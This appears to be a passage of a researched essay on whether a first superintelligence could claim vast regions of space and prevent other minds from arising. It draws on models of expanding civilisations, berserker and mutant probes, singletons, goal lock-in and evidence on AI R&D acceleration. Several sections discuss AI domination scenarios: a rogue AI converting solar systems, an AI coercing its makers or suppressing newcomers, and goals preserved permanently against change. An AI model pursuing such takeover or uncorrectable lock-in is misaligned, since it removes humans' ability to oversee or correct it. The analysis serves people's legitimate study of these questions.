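
The regions of different civilisations can also overlap. A rival that starts now from 25 billion light-years away can never reach the Earth, but it can reach some of the galaxies that probes from the Earth could have reached. Any rival closer than 33 billion light-years could take part of the Earth's region.

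All these limits depend on the standard model's assumption that dark energy keeps a constant density. Ord pointed out that some evidence casts doubt on this model. If the acceleration weakened, the results would be roughly similar, but if it stopped, the limits might not hold.

### How quickly expanding fronts fill space

A first superintelligence could claim the whole reachable region only if nobody else started expanding in or near it. Armstrong and Sandberg showed how much a head start matters by counting the galaxies from which probes could already have reached the Milky Way. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have come from 263,000 galaxies if they launched a billion years ago, and from 77 million if they launched five billion years ago. Raising the speed to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the first figure by only about seven.

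Kipping's model turns this kind of count into a share of space. It has three parameters. Each galaxy spawns spreading systems, such as self-replicating probes, at a constant rate λ. Each system spreads in all directions at speed u. Nothing can spawn before a chosen start time. Once a spreading system reaches a galaxy, that galaxy never returns to its original state.

The filled fraction of space is:

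f = 1 − exp(−X)

X is the average number of spreading systems that would have reached a given galaxy by now, including any that began there. If these systems start independently, the chance that none has arrived is exp(−X). Half of space is filled when X is 0.69, and 99.9 per cent when X is 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the rate at which systems start takes the universe from half full to almost full. To calculate X, Kipping takes each past moment and finds the volume of space around a galaxy from which a system starting then could have arrived by now. He multiplies that volume by the rate at which systems start per unit volume, then adds up the results over time. Systems that started early count for more, partly because galaxies were closer together then.

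Kipping considered two start times for the spread of intelligent life. Astronomers have found small planets around a star that is about 11 billion years old, so rocky planets existed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old. If intelligent life always takes as long to evolve as it did on Earth, about 4.5 billion years, it could not have started spreading before the universe was 7.3 billion years old. He thought it more realistic that some planets formed earlier or some life evolved faster, so his second start time was when the universe was 4.5 billion years old.

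With the earlier start, fronts moving at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million had ever produced a spreading system. With the later start, it would take one in 240,000. If the fronts move at close to light speed, the earlier start requires only one galaxy in a billion, or one star in 10^20, because a front that moves ten times as fast fills a thousand times the volume.

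These results assume a spawn rate rather than estimate one. They show that almost any rate would be enough to fill most of the universe, as long as expanding civilisations arise repeatedly. If every large galaxy contained a few human-level civilisations, and one in a million of those went on to expand, most of the universe would already be full.

### Why rarity delays the filling so little

Kipping also worked out a simpler case, in which space does not expand. Suppose that a front started s years ago. It now has radius us and volume (4π/3)u³s³. If there are n galaxies per unit of volume, new fronts start at a rate of nλ per unit of volume. Adding up the volumes of all the fronts that have started over a time T gives X = (π/3)nλu³T⁴, if we ignore the very small chance that a galaxy spawns a system of its own. Half of space is filled when X equals ln 2, so the time this takes is:

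T = (3 ln 2 / (π n λ u³))^(1/4)

This estimate uses n = 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years) and λ = 10⁻⁹ per galaxy per billion years. Light travels 306.6 megaparsecs in a billion years, so for fronts at light speed, the expression in brackets is about 2.08 divided by 0.00091, or 2,300, and its fourth root is 6.9 billion years. For fronts at a tenth of light speed, the expression is a thousand times larger and the result is 38.9 billion years.

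The spawn rate λ has little effect on T because the total volume of the fronts grows with the fourth power of time. In twice the time, twice as many fronts start and the oldest grow twice as wide in all three dimensions, so the total volume is 16 times as large. If λ were 10,000 times smaller, filling half of space would take only ten times as long. The extreme rarity of expanding civilisations would therefore be a weaker reason than it might seem to think that they will take extremely long to meet.

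This holds only while the fronts outrun the expansion of space, which the simple formula ignores. At a tenth of light speed, a front that starts today can never get further than 1.65 billion comoving light-years, but the simple formula has it covering 3.9 billion in the time needed to fill half of space. Kipping's full formula, carried forward indefinitely with the same values and the earlier start, gives an X that levels off at about 0.17. The slow fronts would then fill only about 16 per cent of space, and the spawn rate would have to be about four times higher for them to reach half. Kipping cautions against extending his model to the far future because star formation is declining, and allowing for that would lower the share filled further. So if expanding civilisations are both slow and very rare, most of the universe stays permanently open to new minds.

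### Estimating how far apart the rivals are

The physicist S. Jay Olson published the first calculation of this kind in 2015. Kipping's formula for the fraction of space still untouched is a deliberately simplified version of Olson's, and the two are almost the same. In Olson's model, civilisations convert part of the matter they reach into radiation after a delay. He also allowed for competition between different strategies and for the effect of this activity on the expansion of the universe. These details affect what the territory would look like and what happens to its resources, but Kipping's three parameters largely determine how fast space fills.

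In work that followed, Olson also estimated how often civilisations start expanding, by treating humanity's date as typical of the dates at which they do so. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, adopted this method in a simpler model. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space that it occupies, and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. No other grabby civilisation can start inside its territory. Their model has three parameters:

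- the speed at which all grabby civilisations expand
- a timescale that sets how often they arise
- a power, n, that describes how the chance of their arising grows with time

The power comes from an idea the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. He supposed that life has to pass through several hard steps on the way to intelligence, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one hard step within a time T is roughly proportional to T, so the chance of completing n in sequence is roughly proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has about 64 times the chance of producing intelligent life. Medical researchers use the same mathematics for cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in a single cell.

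Carter's model predicts that on the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others. Hanson and colleagues used this prediction to estimate the number of steps. If there are e steps in a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, the average gap is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Life appeared on Earth about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which suggests 12.5 steps. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests 3.9. These estimates are weak evidence because they differ so much and come from a single planet. Hanson and colleagues chose six as a cautious middle value for their model and considered anything from three to 12 plausible.

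Hanson and colleagues set the timescale by assuming that our date is a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations start. This assumption depends on disputed reasoning about our place in history. They inferred that these civilisations expand fast because we see no visibly altered regions in the sky. Under these assumptions, grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density the researchers use, a sphere containing that many galaxies would have a radius of 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. On the same assumptions, our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to two billion years if they expand.

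Human-level civilisations could still be common in this model, because most might never expand. The more of them there are for each one that expands, the more likely we are to have had neighbours. Hanson and colleagues found that we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever arisen in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 expand. This fraction falls in proportion to the number of neighbours, so to fit the 880,000 civilisations of the earlier illustration into the Milky Way, only about one in nine billion could expand.

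### If there were no hard steps

Mills and colleagues (2025), in the journal Science Advances, challenged the hard-steps model by proposing that none of the steps to human intelligence need have been intrinsically improbable. On their account, the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex life, and each major development became possible once the environment had changed enough to support it. Humans would then have arrived late because the planet took a long time to change. Events that seem to have happened only once may also have explanations other than low probability.

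The grabby aliens model can allow for waiting times of this kind. Hanson and colleagues note that delays shorten the period available for hard steps and so lower the estimate of n. But if there were no hard steps at all, the model would have no basis for its steep power law, or for the estimates of distance and meeting time that depend on it. In their simulations, a lower power spreads the starting dates further apart, gives each civilisation more galaxies and postpones the meetings, which would favour whoever started first.

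Mills and colleagues' account could also imply the opposite. If intelligence tends to arise wherever a planet becomes suitable, there may be many more civilisations that could expand, and each would have less room. Which effect is stronger depends on how many suitable planets there are and how many civilisations go on to expand, and the dispute about hard steps does not settle either number.

Kipping regards the reliance on hard steps as a weakness of the grabby aliens model and avoids it by using a constant spawn rate, so this criticism doesn't apply to his conclusion that fronts fill space easily. But he doesn't estimate the spawn rate, so we can't use his model to calculate how far away the nearest rival is.

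### A region for each

Whether the first superintelligence has rivals depends on the distance considered. A civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years. If two civilisations in the same galaxy each started expanding at a random time within the same billion years, the chance that they would start within 200,000 years of each other is about 0.04 per cent. Unless expanding civilisations are very common, the first in a galaxy will almost certainly cross it before a second starts.

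The same front would take two billion years to cross a billion light-years, or longer once the expansion of space is included. A rival at that distance can start several hundred million years later and still claim a large territory. The first superintelligence in the universe would have the longest lead, and in Hanson and colleagues' simulations the earliest civilisations tend to end up with the largest regions. But even a territory of 30 million galaxies is less than a thousandth of the region that one civilisation could reach if it had no rivals. If the grabby aliens model is roughly right, each superintelligence prevents others from arising only in its own surroundings, and together they fill the universe.

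Rivals also increase the losses from delay, which strengthens the safety motive for expanding early. With no rivals, a civilisation that waited 100 million years would lose about 2 per cent of the galaxies it could reach. With neighbours on all sides expanding at half the speed of light, the same delay would move every border 25 million light-years inward. That would remove about 5 per cent of the volume of the largest territories in the model and nearly 30 per cent of the volume of the smallest.

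In the simulations, civilisations that start late tend to appear in the gaps where the fronts of older civilisations are about to meet, and they get only the small territories that remain. Once those gaps have closed, a new mind can arise only in space that a civilisation already holds.

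## Could other minds arise inside the territory it held?

A superintelligence could keep other minds from arising in its territory by using up the planets and stars that life would need to evolve, by destroying or disarming newcomers as they appear, or by governing them so that they never become independent. The last two methods would require it to keep watch and act the same way everywhere in its territory for billions of years.

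### Using up the planets

In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Berezin (2018) proposed that the first life to achieve interstellar travel eradicates all its competitors by growing. He compared this to a construction crew demolishing an anthill because it has no reason to protect the ants, not because it has anything against them. The settlers might try to be careful, but Berezin doubted that their self-replicating probes would be. He thought that a single rogue AI could fill a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself and turn every solar system into a supercomputer.

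By his figures, life could cross the Galaxy in as little as 100,000 years, whereas intelligence took 3.5 billion years to evolve on Earth. Settlers would therefore reach nearly every planet with life long before intelligence evolved there, and most of the life they destroyed would be microbial. They could destroy it without landing, because a complete swarm of mirrors around a star could block the light that life on its planets needs.

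Eradication is less certain than Berezin suggests. He counts only what keeps growing as life, so his argument excludes by definition any civilisation that stops growing. A growing civilisation also need not use everything. Probes like Ivliev's, which build on airless bodies, would leave living planets untouched. Even if settlers used up a whole region, life could begin again there on the planets of new stars after the settlers died out.

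### Destroying or governing newcomers

If living planets survive, new species can evolve on them, and the superintelligence has to decide what to do about them. The harshest policy is that of the berserker, a self-replicating probe that hunts down other civilisations. The name comes from Fred Saberhagen's series of novels. *The Great Silence* (1983), by the astronomer David Brin, argues that such machines need appear only once to determine conditions across the whole Galaxy, where each new species would then die soon after discovering radio. In *Xenology*, he adds that a civilisation might release them by accident.

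Armstrong and Sandberg concluded in 2013 that even berserkers that copy themselves slowly would very likely have reached and destroyed humanity by now. Our survival is therefore evidence that no machines sterilise every world they find, but it is weaker evidence against machines that wait for a signal. Suppose a base d light-years away attacks when it detects a radio transmission, using ships that travel at half the speed of light. The signal takes d years to reach the base, and the ships take 2d years to reach us. Humans have used radio for roughly 120 years, so an attack could have reached us only from a base within about 40 light-years.

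By the same arithmetic, if a species can go from its first radio transmission to its own superintelligence in 200 years, the first superintelligence would need a base within about 67 light-years of every star to suppress it. Covering a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick would take at least six million bases, or about one for every 16,000 stars. Self-replicating probes could build that many, but each base would have to recognise a threat and act on its own judgement. Disarming newcomers without killing them would take just as many bases, and each would need better judgement.

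Newcomers could also survive under some policies of suppression. Berezin recounts Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler, in which intelligent species give up uncontrolled growth and try to destroy any life that does not give it up. A species that accepted this restriction could live, but it would no longer be fully independent.

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a forum post, compares eradication, persuasion and coercion as ways a dominant AI could stop its makers from expanding. Persuasion would have to convince everyone permanently. Eradication would leave the sky empty only if the AI also chose not to expand. The post favours coercion because an AI could have many reasons to use it, such as believing that expansion is dangerous or immoral. It infers from the empty sky that something like this happens wherever civilisations build such AI. This inference assumes that every dominant AI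 dislikes expansion, and Hart and Wright criticised this kind of assumption about shared motives. The comparison is still useful for a superintelligence that rules over foreign species, because coercion would let it keep them alive without risking a rival.

A first superintelligence might rule lightly. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a superintelligent machine that its subjects would hardly notice because it enforces only a few background conditions, such as security. Thousands of species could evolve under such a ruler and run their own affairs, but they would need permission to launch a self-replicating probe.

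### Reserves, and minds of its own making

A superintelligence might instead leave young species alone. John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973 to explain why we have met nobody from elsewhere. On this view, advanced civilisations know about the Earth but avoid contact so that life here can develop naturally. In a passage that Science Frontiers reprinted, Brin compared the silence of the sky to that of a nursery in which "adults speak softly".

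A large civilisation could set aside reserves for other minds while giving up little. If it reserved one star in 10,000 across the Milky Way, it would leave about ten million systems in which minds might evolve. However, a planet that began with microbes and developed at the Earth's pace would need protection for more than three billion years.

Critics of the zoo hypothesis object that a single dissenter could break the ban on contact. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan argued in *The Galactic Club or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) that civilisations scattered across the Galaxy might form several separate groups, and that one group's rules would not bind the others. A superintelligence that arose long before anyone else would have an easier task, because later species would grow up under its rules. In simulations by T. W. Hair (2011), the gaps between the first few civilisations were about as long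 as geological epochs, which would give the first ample time to establish such rules. The superintelligence would still need its own distant bases to obey them.

The superintelligence could also fill its territory with minds it made itself, such as copies of its own mind, subordinates, descendants or whole simulated populations. These would be other minds in the ordinary sense, but the preclusion claim concerns minds that arise independently and are free to act on their own goals.

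| Minds inside the territory | Independent origin? | Free to act against the superintelligence? | Does preclusion fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A species in a reserve that it may leave | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A species under permanent government | Yes | No | No, although another species exists |
| Copies and subordinates | No | Not while they keep the goals they received | No |
| Simulated people | No | Not while the superintelligence controls the simulation | No |
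| Descendants with their own goals | No | Yes | Not strictly, but the region has rival powers |

The superintelligence could therefore prevent new lines of intelligence from arising even if its territory were full of minds, whatever their moral worth. Descendants with their own goals make its success harder to judge, because they are not a new line of intelligence, but the superintelligence no longer controls every mind in its territory.

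### Would it remain a single power?

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain. A singleton need not be a single mind. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a moral code that people have reason to adopt because its followers favour one another. Several singletons can exist if they are too far apart to affect one another. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

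Distance makes it hard for a singleton to rule a galaxy from one place. Suppose a base on the far side of the Galaxy discovers a young civilisation about to launch self-replicating probes and asks the central government for instructions. The question would take 100,000 years to arrive, and the answer would take another 100,000 to return. If the newcomers spread at half the speed of light, they could cross the Galaxy by the time the answer arrived, so the base must decide for itself. A galactic singleton would therefore have to resemble Bostrom's moral code, with every base following the same rules and expecting the others to follow them too.

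Superintelligences with identical goals might still come into conflict. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers superintelligences with the preference "I want high reward". Adding another with the same preference does little for the existing ones, because the newcomer wants the reward for itself. Bostrom is discussing superintelligences from different civilisations, but an exact copy can also become a competitor if its goal refers to whoever holds it. To avoid this, the superintelligence would have to choose goals that refer to the state of the world, or rewrite its copies' goals so that they worked for the original.

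The goals would also have to last. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve complex values for a very long time by storing them digitally, correcting errors and keeping copies in many places. They conclude that institutions built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

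A simple example shows how powerful error correction can be. Suppose a system's goals fill a file of a billion bits, and each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong by the next check, independently of the other copies. At each check, the system compares the copies and resets every copy to the majority value. With five copies, the majority value would be wrong for about 10,000 bits at the first check. With 21 copies, and a check every thousand years for a billion years, the chance that even one bit changes permanently is about 3 per cent. With 31 copies, it is about three in a billion.

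A majority vote among copies can correct independent errors, but a design flaw that all the copies share, or a base that deliberately alters them, could defeat it. The method also works best if the goals form a separate file that the rest of the mind consults but never changes. If a mind's goals are mixed up with everything it has learned, it cannot freeze the goals without freezing some of its learning too. Each base would also have to interpret the goals, even if its copy were exact. Two bases with the same rule against "dangerous" newcomers might disagree about which species it covers, and neither could consult the other in time.

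### Mutant probes

If error correction fails, some probes might begin to consume others for raw material. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could reduce the number of probes, which might explain why we see none. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this idea with equations that ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. He simulated 500 stars in the part of the Galaxy that he considered habitable, and connected them in a network along which probes could travel. At each star, the number of original probes R and the number of predators P change as follows:

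dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP − outflow + inflow

dP/dt = b_P PR − d_P P − outflow + inflow

K is the largest number of original probes that the star can support, b_R is the rate at which they copy themselves, and d_R is the rate at which predators consume them. The predators multiply only by consuming original probes, at a rate set by b_P, and they fail at rate d_P.

In Forgan's main simulation, each star could support 20,000 original probes. If we ignore travel between stars, the populations balance at 1,000 original probes and about 430 predators per star. The predators keep the original population 95 per cent below its maximum without eliminating it. When Forgan greatly reduced travel between stars, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle but ended with similar totals. When he varied the copying rate from star to star, the populations kept rising and falling. Large numbers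 of original probes survived in every case. His values were illustrative, so the simulations cannot predict how many probes a real galaxy would contain.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives a geometrical reason for doubting that predator probes would overtake the originals. The predators start later and must also stop to copy themselves, so they always occupy a smaller region than the originals have reached. This argument assumes that the originals never run out of new space. In a single galaxy they eventually do, and the predators can then catch up.

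Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed the assumption that matters most. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids. Their equations for the original probes x and the mutants y are:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new term Ay represents the mutants' growth from ordinary resources, and Bx represents original probes turning into mutants. Chen and colleagues assume that A is larger than the mutants' failure rate γ, so the mutants multiply even without prey. The original probes begin to decline when the mutant population y exceeds (α − B)/β, which is 1.98 with their example values. The mutant population always passes that level eventually and keeps growing, so the original line dies out.

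After such a takeover, machines would still fill the territory, but the first superintelligence would no longer control it. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen repeatedly, with new mutants replacing old ones. They also say that natural selection could produce many species of probe. If so, new intelligences might evolve from the superintelligence's own machines, even if it had used up every planet with life. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights would reduce this risk.

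Chen and colleagues warn against instructions that make a faulty probe shut itself down, a safeguard that Ivliev recommends. They argue that if a probe's ability to feed depends on its ability to recognise its own kind, one mutation might damage both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes. The population would then stop growing exponentially. Their advice suits a designer who wants probes to spread above all else, but a superintelligence that wanted to keep control might prefer a smaller population of its own probes to a larger one that had replaced them.

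### Where two territories meet

When two expanding civilisations meet, neither is a singleton in the region where they can reach each other. They might fight, settle on a border or trade. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers the case where star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Each side could then keep its original holdings indefinitely, apart from those it traded or gave away.

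Defenders would have an advantage because an invading army would have to carry the fuel it needs to stop, as Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do, while the defenders could use all the material around their own star. But an attacker who only wants to destroy does not have to brake. A one-kilogram object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3.3 million tonnes of TNT. A border might therefore be secure against conquest but not against bombardment, and each side would have reason to spread its industry over many small sites.

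Rivalry could leave less room for new minds. Bostrom worries about arms races, and cites a model by Hanson in which competing colonists use up the resources of space unless a singleton restrains them. Trade would give neighbouring powers something to lose by fighting. Moving matter between stars takes a lot of energy, so they would mostly exchange information such as designs and discoveries. They might also cooperate against newcomers, since a third expanding power would threaten both.

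In his draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom asks whether such powers would develop common norms. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host might include superintelligences, civilisations that span galaxies, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

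Members of the host Bostrom describes might agree because advanced minds tend to reach the same values. Those in contact could develop norms as human societies do. Members too far apart to communicate might still cooperate by predicting one another's choices. Each would expect others to follow a norm only if minds like itself did, and so would follow it too. Bostrom also allows for a host whose members conflict or never coordinate.

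Bostrom argues that we should make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the cosmic host's norms and does not try to impose its own goals on everyone. Whether it left room for other minds would also depend on how much it valued additional resources. Bostrom notes that most people would prefer the certainty of one galaxy to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A mind that valued every galaxy equally would have no preference between the two. A mind with preferences more like most people's would be more willing to accept a border, and perhaps to leave some planets for others.

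Bostrom does not know what the norms would be. He lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of available energy, and more votes for earlier civilisations. A newcomer would have equal standing under the first rule and almost none under the other two. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that his idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens would expand, and whether such different minds would reason alike. The last assumption is crucial for civilisations that never meet, because one that reasoned differently would have no cause to follow the others' norms, and they could not reach it to enforce them.

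## Would human-level minds stay near home?

Frontiers and territories matter only if some civilisation expands. On the alternative view, none does, because intelligence stays near the human level and human-level minds stay near their home stars. Both conditions would have to hold for as long as each civilisation lasts, which could be millions of years. Delaying superintelligence or interstellar travel by a few centuries would barely change how much of the Galaxy remained open to new minds.

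### Would machines go on improving themselves?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply that an explosion might not follow if good ideas become harder to find or the machines run short of something they need for research.

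They start from a standard economic model of innovation:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power they need to reach a given level of ability, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of L^λ/A^β, so growth slows as A rises if L stays the same. If AI does all the research and the labour it supplies rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which keeps rising if λ is larger than β and keeps falling if it is smaller.

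*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) expresses the same condition in doublings. Progress accelerates only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance, and this holds over many doublings. Photocopiers don't meet this condition. Xerox's first successful copier, released in 1959, let the company's engineers work slightly faster, but this did not set off an explosion in copier design. Based on estimates from several kinds of software, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-accelerating software loop at about even.

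Technology as a whole seems to fall far short of the threshold for a self-sustaining explosion. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy, 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, doubling the number of researchers raises the level of technology by only about 24 per cent. An explosion in software would therefore not automatically bring one in the mining machines or rocket engines that expansion requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect very fast progress, because the supply of AI research would grow so quickly. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold each year for a decade after matching human research, producing over 300 years of technological progress at today's rate.

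A limit on the intelligence of individual minds would not keep a civilisation near its present level. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI systems, each as good as a human expert. If their number grew fivefold each year, they would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers in about three years and all eight billion people in about seven, even if no system became cleverer.

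### The case for a plateau

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding doubts that a shortage of human programmers is the main thing holding machines back. Even a million times as many programmers would soon be limited by hardware production and energy, and progress would again depend on the growth of the whole economy. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its fastest chips to design faster ones. This feedback loop has not produced runaway growth, and Intel's growth slowed as the company became larger.

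Vinding adds that most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers can double their efficiency a couple of times at most. But a civilisation can also build more of them. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives out some 19 trillion times as much, so humanity could double its energy use about 44 times without leaving the solar system.

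Cunningham and colleagues also list possible shortages of human judgement, data, and the computing power needed to train models, run them and test new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug trials in humans as an example of experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is. Two members of Cunningham's team wrote in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

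Bottlenecks of this kind slow research without stopping it. Even if a century's worth of progress at today's rate took 10,000 years, a thousand times longer than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a civilisation that lasted a million years would make 10,000 years' worth. The alternative therefore needs a permanent ceiling close to the human level, and no known law of physics imposes one. Machines already beat the best humans at chess and Go. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, so just matching the brain would be a large gain. They think the limit is probably far beyond the brain, which can use only methods that living cells can carry out.

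### Evidence from AI laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual increase per point has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. They consider both numbers very uncertain and think the second has been rising.

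Newer evidence shows faster progress, though people still do essential parts of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation of the company, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

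Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

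Results at OpenAI are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) points out that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. It also reports that researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea, while some described developing ideas for its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

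In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could make such a discovery alone. They asked recent models to find an improvement as good as a training technique from a paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time.

In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI self-improvement sustains itself if the feedback grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. A system can progress rapidly without reaching that point, or pass it before anyone notices an acceleration. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided, and it is not inevitable that it will. The Decoder reports that the company thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. All these measurements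 cover a few months or years on one planet, and even a century of slow progress would be weak evidence for a ceiling that has to last for millions of years.

### Growth that cannot last

If intelligence does stop near the human level, something must also keep human-level minds near home. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum propose that limits on growth could do this. The Earth has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so people cannot increase their use of its resources exponentially for ever. On Easter Island, running out of resources probably contributed to a large fall in population. The !Kung San of the Kalahari, by contrast, have human intelligence without exponential growth. Other civilisations may face the same choice between slow growth and collapse.

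Exponential growth would certainly end soon. If humanity's energy use rose by 2 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 1,500 years, and the output of all the Galaxy's stars some 1,300 years later. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so no fleet could spread fast enough to keep up with that growth. Haqq-Misra and Baum also mention this limit, and suggest that a civilisation pursuing rapid growth may collapse because its growth outpaces its migration.

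But settlers can fill the Galaxy without growing exponentially. The volume behind a frontier that moves at a constant speed grows only with the cube of time, though Haqq-Misra and Baum quote Hart's description of such a frontier, moving outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, as an example of exponential growth. A much slower civilisation would still fill the Galaxy in a billion years if its frontier advanced by five light-years every 50,000 years, or if its settled stars doubled in number every 27 million years. Growth this slow seems compatible with almost any standard of sustainable living. Slow-growing civilisations would leave the Galaxy unfilled only if they were young or stopped spreading.

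Collapse is the stronger part of the sustainability solution. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that a civilisation could settle the whole Galaxy and then collapse without leaving traces that we have detected. New minds could then evolve on the worlds it abandoned.

### Limited range and colonies that stop

In the 1990s the physicist Geoffrey Landis proposed that expansion could stop without any disaster. He assumed that ships have a maximum range and that each colony either founds others or permanently loses interest. Settlement then spreads like water seeping through porous rock, a process mathematicians call percolation, and it stops if too few colonies found new ones.

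The simplest version counts each colony's active successors. If an active colony can reach N unsettled stars, and a fraction p of the colonies it founds become active, it has Np active successors on average. The expansion stops after a finite number of colonies if Np is below one, and can continue indefinitely if Np is above one. Colonies compete for the same stars, which raises the value of p needed for indefinite expansion. On a cubic grid where each star has six neighbours, that value is about 31 per cent, compared with 17 per cent by the simple count.

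Below the threshold, a galaxy full of intelligent life could contain separate clusters of colonies that never meet. Just above it, settlement spreads without limit but leaves large empty regions, surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding, where new minds could arise.

Ships with a longer range lower the share of colonies that must continue for expansion to go on. Hart counted about 100 stars within 20 light-years of the Sun. With that range, by the simple count, expansion would stop only if fewer than one colony in 100 continued. Halving the range would leave about 12 stars within reach and raise the threshold to 8 per cent. The result also depends on the assumption that colonies that stop never resume. If each stopped colony had one chance in 1,000 of resuming in each millennium, 63 per cent would resume within a million years.

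In simulations from 2019, Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also let the stars move. A star drifting at 30 kilometres per second covers ten light-years in 100,000 years, so clusters do not stay fixed, and a colony with short-range ships can wait for new neighbours to arrive. In the simulations, settlers with ships of modest speed could readily fill the Milky Way. But when settlements lasted only a limited time, the Galaxy could reach a steady state in which some habitable systems remained empty, and a planet like the Earth might go unvisited for long periods.

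An equation that ecologists use for species living on scattered patches of habitat shows why. Let X be the share of habitable systems that settlers occupy, r the rate at which each settlement would found others if every site were free, and T the average time that a settlement lasts. Then:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X) − X/T

The share of systems that are settled levels off at 1 − 1/(rT), where r is the rate at which each settlement founds others and T is how long a settlement lasts. If each settlement founds another every 100,000 years and lasts 125,000 years, settlers occupy 20 per cent of the systems. If settlements last a million years, they occupy 90 per cent. If settlements last less than 100,000 years, settlement dies out.

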